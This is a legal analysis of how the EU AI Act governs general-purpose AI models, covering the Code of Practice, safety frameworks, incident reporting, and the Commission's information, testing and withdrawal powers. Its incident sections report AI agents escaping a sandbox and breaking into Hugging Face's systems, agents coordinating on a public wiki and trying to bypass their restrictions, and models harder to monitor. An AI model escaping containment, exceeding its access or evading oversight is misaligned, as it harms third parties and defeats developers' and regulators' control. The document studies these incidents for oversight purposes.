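### The safety framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how the company will assess and reduce systemic risk across its models. It must cover when during development the company will run extra tests, its criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. The company must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed.

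The company must confirm the Framework, which means obtaining all necessary internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the earlier example, the company that notified on 15 March and released its model on 1 October would have to confirm its Framework by 12 April.

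These limits can delay a release even though the notification cannot. The other company in that example realised on 28 September, three days before its planned release, that its model would cross the threshold. If it has signed the Code but has no Framework yet, it cannot release the model before 12 October, even if its board approves a Framework on 28 September. The wait starts with the company's own approval. The AI Office may receive the Framework only a week before release, and its approval is not required.

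### Tests before release

During development, the company runs lighter tests at the points it has chosen, such as each time training computation doubles or before engineers connect the model to new tools. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards.

The company must carry out a full assessment at least once before release. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory must consider at least the four systemic risks that the Commission gives as examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

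Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the company that discovered its problem on 28 September would probably have to wait until late October.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as a safe reference, or the company searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This case may arise quite often at first because outside evaluation is still developing and its methods may be inconsistent, as the European Commission acknowledges.

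Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent to the notified bodies of product law, but they don't issue certificates. The company has to explain whether and how their findings influenced its release decision, but it may release the model even if they advise against it.

### The provider's own decision

Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To do this, it usually defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might be a model that helps an expert work faster, and a higher tier might be a model that carries out a whole attack alone. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

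If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has to hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This applies during development and use as well as at release, so the signatory might have to interrupt training.

The commitment constrains companies, because a company that released a model against its own criteria would break the Code and probably Article 55 too. The commitment's weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. Companies must justify their criteria to the AI Office, but the Code sets no common limit, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions about release.

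Samwald and colleagues try to reduce the conflict of interest inside the company. A large signatory can fulfil the relevant measure by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and having an executive monitor it who still works for the company but has no responsibility for research or products.

### The Model Report

The company then writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report must also include the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

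The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days late "to facilitate the placing on the market", but only if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to cover only the reasons for proceeding and any material changes the model brings to the general risk landscape. For a release on 1 October, the Office might not receive the full test results until about 22 October, three weeks after customers started using the model.

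An official who wanted to study the evidence before release would therefore have to obtain it some other way. The AI Office also does not have to accept the report before the provider can rely on it. An assessed model can serve as a safe reference for later models once the Office "has received" its report, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think the assessed model's risks are unacceptable.

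If the company later makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. It must give the Office any updated report within five business days of confirming it, again with a possible delay of 15 business days. For its most capable models, it must normally provide an update at least every six months.

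### Security and incidents

The security commitment also starts in development, because a model can be stolen before release. The company must keep a register of every place where it stores a model's parameters, encrypt the parameters and limit who can access them. It must protect the model at least against about ten experienced attackers working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. It must also guard against the model itself, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The commitment ends when the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

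The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

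The table brings the duties together. For Article 55, it gives the dates that apply to signatories of the Code.

| Duty | When it is due | Who sees the result | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Ready at release, then kept current | AI Office, on request | Nobody |
| Information for companies building on the model | From release; further answers normally within 14 days | Those companies | Nobody |
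| Copyright policy | Throughout the lifecycle | No routine recipient | Nobody |
| Summary of training content | At release | The public | Nobody |
| EU representative | Before release | AI Office deals with the representative | Nobody, though the representative may resign |
| Safety framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, whichever comes first | AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | Nobody |
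| Full risk assessment | Before release | AI Office, through the Model Report | The provider, under its own criteria |
| Outside evaluation | Before release, with two exceptions | The provider, and the AI Office through the Model Report | Nobody |
| Model Report | By release; full version up to 15 business days later on conditions | AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Nobody |
| Security measures | Throughout the lifecycle, until publication or deletion of the weights | AI Office, through the Model Report | Nobody |
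| Serious incident reports | Two to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nobody |

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

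The European Commission will focus on whether companies that sign the Code follow it, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a company that leaves out a chapter loses the advantages of signing for the duties in that chapter. X therefore has to show by other means that it meets the rules on documentation and copyright.

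Meta has the same duties under the Act as its competitors, but the Code's deadlines don't bind it, so it could in principle report to the AI Office on a different schedule. Staying out of the Code gives a company some freedom over its methods, though it will probably still have to justify them against the Code. The Commission expects non-signatories to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

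### Is a model in development covered at all?

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Yet the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and expects the provider to manage systemic risk from then on. The Commission's guidelines quote the exclusion in Article 3(63) but do not explain how to reconcile it with this expectation.

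The exclusion almost certainly does not free a developer from every duty until release, although read literally it would. A provider must notify as soon as it knows that its model will cross the threshold, and under Recital 114 it should evaluate the model before first placing it on the market. Neither rule would have much effect if the Act applied to a model only from release.

It makes more sense to treat release as the event that brings earlier conduct within the Act. A provider is by definition someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. Once a company has done both, the Commission can examine whether it assessed the risks during training, and a company that failed to do so is in breach. A company that abandons a model before release never becomes its provider. This reading fits the Act's wording well, but it leaves a company's position uncertain during training, when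 nobody can be sure the model will be released.

The Commission appears to go further and treat the duties as binding from the start of pre-training. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether that reading is correct, but a company that intends to release its model would be wise to follow it, because the Commission will enforce the Act accordingly.

The dispute matters much less for models already on the market. If OpenAI or Google improves such a model in the laboratory, the improved version is already subject to the duties. But if the company starts a new large pre-training run, that counts as a new model, and it is again unclear whether the duties apply before release.

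### Internal use and limited previews

The Commission counts a company's internal use of a model as release, even if the company doesn't sell access to it, when the company uses the model in a process that is essential to a product or service it supplies to others, or in one that affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that uses a new model to screen job applicants in Dublin has therefore released it, but one that only uses it to summarise staff meetings probably has not.

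Software development is harder to classify. Suppose a company's engineers use an unreleased model to write most of the code for its commercial chatbot. The Commission could argue that this process is essential to the chatbot. The company could reply that it is using the model for development, which Article 3(63) excludes, and that it could have written the code another way. The company's position would be stronger if it used the model only to design experiments for a future model, because no current product would then depend on the unreleased one.

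Recital 97 offers some support for a broad reading of the Act's reach. It says that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are inessential and do not affect anyone's rights, but that models with systemic risk should *always* be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that the exception for internal use does not cover these models. However, a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and Recital 97 also repeats the exclusion for research and development.

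Signatories to the Code have promised more than the narrowest reading of the Act would require. The Code covers a company's own use of its model, and the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due only at release, so it does not settle whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

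Limited previews are easier to classify, because the definition of "making available" sets no minimum number of customers. If ten selected firms in Europe use a model for their ordinary work, the company has released it, whatever it calls the arrangement and even if it charges nothing. The Code lists restricting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard, but a company that does this in the EU will already need its Framework, its assessment and at least an interim report.

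Offering a preview only to American customers does not place the model on the Union market, unless one of them builds it into a product that it sells in Europe. Giving outside evaluators access should not count either, because the Commission's guidelines refer to its handbook on product law, which does not treat handing over a pre-production unit for testing as placing on the market. It is less clear whether a preview counts when customers "test" it while using it in their business, so a company would be taking a risk if it relied on calling that use testing.

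Likewise, letting public authorities examine a model would not amount to a release, because it is not commercial supply. The Next Web reports that the EU tried for months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of some of its models running as agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

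OpenAI confirmed that two of its models were involved, including its flagship, Sol, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had probably released Sol by then, since a flagship is ordinarily a product the company already sells. The public record is less clear about the other model, but much of the legal debate concerns tests before a model's launch, which suggests that OpenAI had not released it. The Commission declined to clarify this in September.

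If OpenAI had placed Sol on the Union market and the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 required OpenAI to assess and mitigate the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, including during tests. This would apply even if the tested version had fewer safeguards than the one customers use, because the Commission regards both as the same model. As a signatory, OpenAI had also promised to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, and to use sandboxes. The escape gives the Commission good reason to ask what precautions OpenAI took, but it does not alone prove an infringement, since a provider can take adequate precautions and still suffer a failure.

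OpenAI also had a duty to report serious incidents concerning Sol. The Act's definition of "serious incident" is written for AI systems and covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company does not obviously fit that definition. But the AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents, and the Code's five-day reporting limit covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model.

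Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This worry seems justified, because the wider definition is in the guidelines and the Code, which lack the force of the Act, and a non-signatory could challenge it. In this case, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

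It is harder to say whether the Act covers the other model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, says experts doubt whether the Act applies to incidents in tests before release. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

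That rule is hard to find in the text. The Act applies to providers that place models on the market, and a company does not "supply" a model commercially when the model escapes. The official might instead rely on the exception for real-world testing, arguing that the test became a real-world one once the agents reached another company's systems. But Article 3 defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, and an accident hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a stronger argument if OpenAI later releases the model in the EU, because it can then examine how the company managed the risks during development.

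The date also matters because the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, although the duties already applied in July. The Commission has said it will fine providers that are not fully compliant from that date, so a continuing weakness in OpenAI's safeguards would put the company at greater risk of a fine than a breach that had ended by July. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission has so far only requested information and has not found an infringement.

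Two other cases show how uneven reporting has been. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left results and hints for one another on a German wiki for software developers. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit flaws in the site. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when.

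In another case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider must report it, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI was late, mistaken or within its rights.

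### Harm before release

These incidents are the best evidence for a serious objection to the Act's design. If a model can break into another company during a test, a law built around market placement may apply too late. Developers can do harm with a model they never sell, and thieves can steal one before its launch.

A licence for release would also have come too late, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, which a developer has to do before it can apply for permission to sell its model. To prevent the break-in, the law would have had to require an authority's approval for the test or for the training before it. Anderljung and colleagues considered a licence to develop frontier models, but most proposals for approval before release would leave training and testing to the developer.

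Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 55 already covers the whole lifecycle, because it names development as a source of systemic risk. The Code also requires tests during training, secure storage and sandboxes long before any customer has access. For a company that sells its models in Europe, the legal text supports this reply. In practice, however, the Commission depends heavily on the company's own account, and it may receive the first detailed evidence about a new model on the day of release or three weeks later.

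The reply is much weaker for a company that trains a highly capable model and keeps it for its own research. Such a company may not count as the model's provider. It could then argue that it had no duty to notify the Commission, which might first learn of the model from the victim of an attack.

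## How the Commission obtains information and tests a model

The AI Office routinely receives some documents, such as the notice that a model will cross the threshold and, from signatories of the Code, the Model Report. To learn more, the Commission can demand information from the provider under Article 91 or test the model under Article 92.

### Requests for information

Article 91, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission could demand the technical file from the company that released its model on 1 October, and probably also records that the Act doesn't specifically require, such as minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

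Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedures in more detail, lets the Commission extend a deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. The Commission must first consider whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

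The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission sends a request for information. This can be quicker than formal correspondence and may show the Office which documents to ask for. The dialogue is optional, so a provider can't refuse to answer a request merely because no dialogue took place.

Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Commission search a model developer's offices or interview its staff. The Commission does have these powers for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, as Mondaq explains. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model might therefore be inspected as the chatbot's supplier, while a company that supplies only the model would not be.

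### Two grounds for testing a model

Article 92, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- **Compliance.** The information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider meets its duties.
- **Systemic risk.** The Office wants to investigate risks at Union level from a model in the stricter class, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

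The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the Commission has to ask for information first. For example, a company might say that its model can't carry out a cyberattack alone and support this with a summary of tests that nobody can repeat. Even if the answer is honest, it may be insufficient, and the Office can then run its own tests.

The Office can start a systemic risk investigation with an evaluation. It doesn't need an alert, because the words "in particular" mean that an alert is only the most obvious reason to start.

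In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Board can object, but Article 92 does not require its consent. Before asking for access, the Office may also hold another structured dialogue, this time about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other ways of reducing systemic risk. The request for access must give reasons as well as a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

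Article 92 does not expressly limit evaluations to models already on the market. But it refers to "the provider", so a company preparing its first European release could refuse an evaluation on the ground that it is not yet a provider. Even if the company agreed, the evaluation itself would not suspend the release.

### Access to weights, code and machines

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API would let the Commission send questions to a model much as a customer does, but a customer usually sees the model with all its filters switched on. Article 2 of the implementing regulation goes much further. It lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request, which could serve purposes such as these:

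| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model thousands of questions and count the dangerous answers |
| Internal access | Try versions or tools that the company does not offer to customers |
| Source code | Check how the company's software runs the model and applies its filters |
| Model weights | Train the model further to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards |
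| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the company has isolated the model and protected it against theft |
| System state during use | Inspect and change the model's working data in the middle of a task |

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also ask for more, because the regulation describes the possible access as "not limited to" those levels. If an evaluation required it, the Commission could presumably ask the provider to prepare a special version of the model.

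The provider must also make the access usable. The Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, because a test of several thousand questions would be impractical if the provider allowed only ten an hour. More generally, the provider must remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the Commission's test questions might train its model to answer them well without making it any safer, and could also work out what the Commission suspects. The Commission may require this only as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. That limit is sensible because companies normally use such logs to detect faults and intruders.

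The Commission may obtain only the access that suits the aims of the evaluation. If it wants to know whether a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, it may not need the model's weights. The Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means, components, conditions and time limit, and the provider can challenge that decision in court. The provider might argue that the Act mentions source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation cannot add them. The Commission has a good reply, because weights fit easily within the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means", and serious tests of safeguards often need them.

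The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Unlike the outside evaluators who test a model before release under the Code, these experts work for the Commission, and the provider doesn't choose them.

The European Commission normally selects experts through an open call with published criteria. It may keep a standing list of people and organisations who have answered a call, and appoint from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

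To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert declares their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

A recent contract with a company that builds AI models does not automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule would be simpler, but few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have presumably worked with such companies. The Commission will have to decide how much independence it can require without losing the expertise it needs.

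Providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Before appointing anyone, the Commission must assess their security arrangements. This matters most if the expert will handle model weights, since a poorly protected copy would give thieves another way to obtain them.

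### What can start an inquiry

The Commission may act on its own initiative, for example after reading a Model Report or a newspaper article. Outsiders can also alert it to a problem.

Besides sending qualified alerts, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel has to substantiate its request and show that the information is necessary and proportionate for its work.

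Article 89(2) gives companies that build on a model the right to complain that its provider has infringed the Act. For example, a software firm might build a tutoring service on another company's model and ask for the technical information the Act entitles it to. If the provider never sends it, the firm can complain to the AI Office, setting out the facts and the rules it thinks the provider has broken. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office a factual basis for requesting information. If the Commission opens formal proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the firm's views before closing them. However, the firm depends on the provider and may prefer to switch to another one rather than complain.

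Employees may know about problems that never appear in a provider's reports, such as a failed test that the company repeated until the model passed. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies. Under Article 87, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report infringements of the Act. The directive works through member states' national laws, so it may be of little help to an engineer employed in California.

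### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office had been talking to providers for a year before it could compel them to answer. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found the approach very cooperative.

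At the end of July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to Euronext. The Commission followed up formally within weeks.

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August. On the weekend of 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted on LinkedIn about enforcing the Act (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026), which may explain the later date. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, but it does not appear to have published the day it sent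 them.

The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the requests concerned copyright and the safety and security of models. More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received them. According to Mondaq, that number refers to the copyright requests, which went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The safety questions therefore probably went to fewer companies than the copyright requests did.

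Virkkunen described their contents in October. According to Constantin, she told the scientific panel that they covered security, including whether providers run models in environments the models cannot escape. In Dublin she also mentioned outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she later called testing by outside experts an obligation under the Act for very capable models. The commitment to outside testing comes from the Code rather than Article 55, so a company that has not signed the Code could respond that its own tests were adequate.

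The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For AI systems under the Office's supervision, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish between "simple" and other requests, so a model provider must answer.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. By October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. If so, the Office followed the sequence it had announced, making formal requests when dialogue did not produce enough information.

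### Further questions in November

On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen disclosed this three days later to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. She said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies.

According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission's new questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

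Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had received incident reports but still did not have a complete picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

This account is less reassuring than the one officials gave in July, when they said that both companies had told them about the break-ins before the public knew. The statements are compatible, because the officials were talking about particular incidents and Virkkunen about several months of them. But the Commission evidently did not learn from early reports of the best-known cases how often such incidents happened.

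### Has an evaluation begun?

No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. The known steps are requests for information, though some news reports describe the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations.

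The AI Office has to consult the AI Board before an evaluation, so the Board's meetings might provide evidence of one. Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions no such consultation. This is weak evidence against an evaluation, because the Board might discuss a case confidentially or in writing, and Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation.

In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing heise, reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself, so that it would not have to rely only on information from providers. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

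Before August, the Commission could examine an unreleased or restricted model only if the company agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not yet given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. Anthropic's agreement to share Mythos in June was therefore voluntary and does not count as an Article 92 evaluation.

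Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's finding that projected staffing looked inadequate. It also cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

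### How far the Commission has to trust providers

In November 2026 Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories objected that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, stronger measures.

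The Commission already has the legal means to do this for test results. With the weights and the source code, its experts could repeat a provider's tests, try harder ones, and see what the model does without its safeguards. Switching off the logs would keep the provider from preparing for those tests. Few product regulators can demand much more. The signatories' complaint is therefore more about whether the Commission uses these powers and has the capacity to do so than about the text of the law. No evaluation is known to have taken place, which supports their complaint.

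The AI Office could have used the systemic-risk ground in Article 92 to test a model immediately after the summer's break-ins, provided that the model was in the stricter class and within the Act's reach. It did not legally have to exchange several rounds of letters first, although it may not yet have had the staff or secure facilities to run a test. A defender of the Commission could argue that four months is a short time, and that asking questions first takes fewer resources and is often enough. Article 92 requires that order when the Commission is checking compliance.

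Claims about computation are harder to verify, even with full access. An evaluator can count a model's parameters from its weights, but cannot reliably determine how much data the company used to train it. In the earlier example of the 200-billion-parameter model, the evaluator could not tell directly from the weights whether the company had used 8 trillion tokens or 15 trillion, and so whether pre-training alone had crossed the threshold. The Commission could demand training records and invoices for computing time, but under Article 91 it must demand them from the provider, not the cloud company that rented out the chips.

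Testing can show that a model is able to break out of a sandbox, but not how many times it has already done so. To learn about past incidents, the Commission needs the company's records or a victim, journalist or employee who comes forward. The threat of fines gives a company a reason to answer truthfully, but the Commission can't obtain records that the company never kept.

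## How the Commission can have a model changed, restricted or withdrawn

If a provider's answers or the AI Office's own tests reveal a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to fix the model or take it off the market, and can fine a provider that refuses. In an emergency, it can also order a provider not to release a model. This power comes from an implementing regulation rather than the Act, and its legal basis is open to doubt.

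### Three kinds of measure

Article 93(1), as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate".

| Measure | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Publish a missing summary of training content |
| (b) Mitigation of risk | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | Make the model refuse to help attack computer networks |
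| (c) Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | Stop offering the model in the EU |

The Commission can require mitigation under point (b) only if the concern about the model comes from an evaluation by the AI Office or its experts. An incident report or the provider's own alarming test results are not enough. No such evaluation is publicly known, so the Commission has probably not been able to use point (b) so far.

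The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Its definitions are similar to those for toys in product law, except that a recall can also mean disabling the system. If the same meanings apply to models, a company withdraws a model by closing its API to new customers and recalls it by also cutting off existing ones.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. During the dialogue, the provider of a model classed as posing systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

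Suppose an evaluation finds that the model released on 1 October can carry out most of a cyberattack alone. The company offers to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to vetted security firms and to have outsiders test the safeguards every three months. If the Commission accepts, it gets those safeguards without a long dispute, and the company keeps the model on the market.

Only providers of models with systemic risk can offer binding commitments, and they cannot use them to settle a copyright dispute. The penalty for breaking a commitment is also unclear. Breaching a binding commitment is a ground for a fine under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act's article on fines does not list it. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen closed proceedings when a provider does not keep its commitments, so it could then pursue the original infringement.

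### Three doubtful points in the wording

There appears to be little published argument about the details of Article 93, although they could decide a case.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is milder than the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission order a platform to end an infringement. Most descriptions of the Article 93 power ignore the difference. Lawfare, for example, describes it as a power to require action. According to Cornelißen, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September 2026 that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Strictly, the provider would have to do these things after the Commission had asked.

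The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request, so in practice a request is closer to an order than the word suggests. Recital 164 also describes requests as a way of enforcing the provider's obligations. But the wording would matter if a rich company preferred to pay the fine and keep selling, because the Commission cannot switch off the company's API itself. The Act's provisions on models also don't expressly let it order internet companies to block access, as national authorities can when a website keeps selling a dangerous toy.

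The wording could also affect court cases, because Article 93 requires a formal decision to make commitments binding but not to request a measure. The Commission might therefore argue that a request is not binding and cannot be challenged. A court would probably reject that argument, since a provider that ignores the request can be fined. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the 2019 market surveillance regulation. The Commission must give reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

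**Point (a) does not cover the duties in Article 55**, such as assessing risks and protecting the model against theft. If a provider fails to meet one of these duties, the Commission has to evaluate the model and request mitigation, ask for a restriction under point (c), or start proceedings for a fine. It can use point (a) to ask for a missing copyright policy without evaluating the model, because that policy is an Article 53 duty.

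The Commission's simplest remedy therefore covers only the less dangerous failures, which is a little odd. Legislators may have wanted officials to test a model before prescribing safeguards for it, because Article 55 leaves providers much freedom in how they manage risk. This is a guess, and legislators may have left out Article 55 through poor drafting. Lawfare describes the power as covering a provider's obligations in general, as does recital 164, but neither can add an article to the list.

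Point (c) has no condition of its own, so read literally, it would let the Commission request the withdrawal of any general-purpose model, even over late paperwork. The general words "necessary and appropriate" and the EU principle of proportionality prevent this by requiring the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that works. According to Cornelißen, Regnier likewise spoke of using the power "in extreme cases and where necessary".

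It is less clear whether the Commission can ask for the withdrawal of a dangerous model that the AI Office has not tested. The provider could argue that if the Commission needs an evaluation to ask for a filter, it must surely need one to ask for a withdrawal. The Commission could reply that legislators required an evaluation in point (b), which covers measures such as filters, but not in point (c), which covers withdrawal, perhaps because some models have to come off the market before anyone has time to test them. The Commission's reading fits the text better, but the Commission would still need other strong evidence, such as incident reports, to convince a court that withdrawal was necessary.

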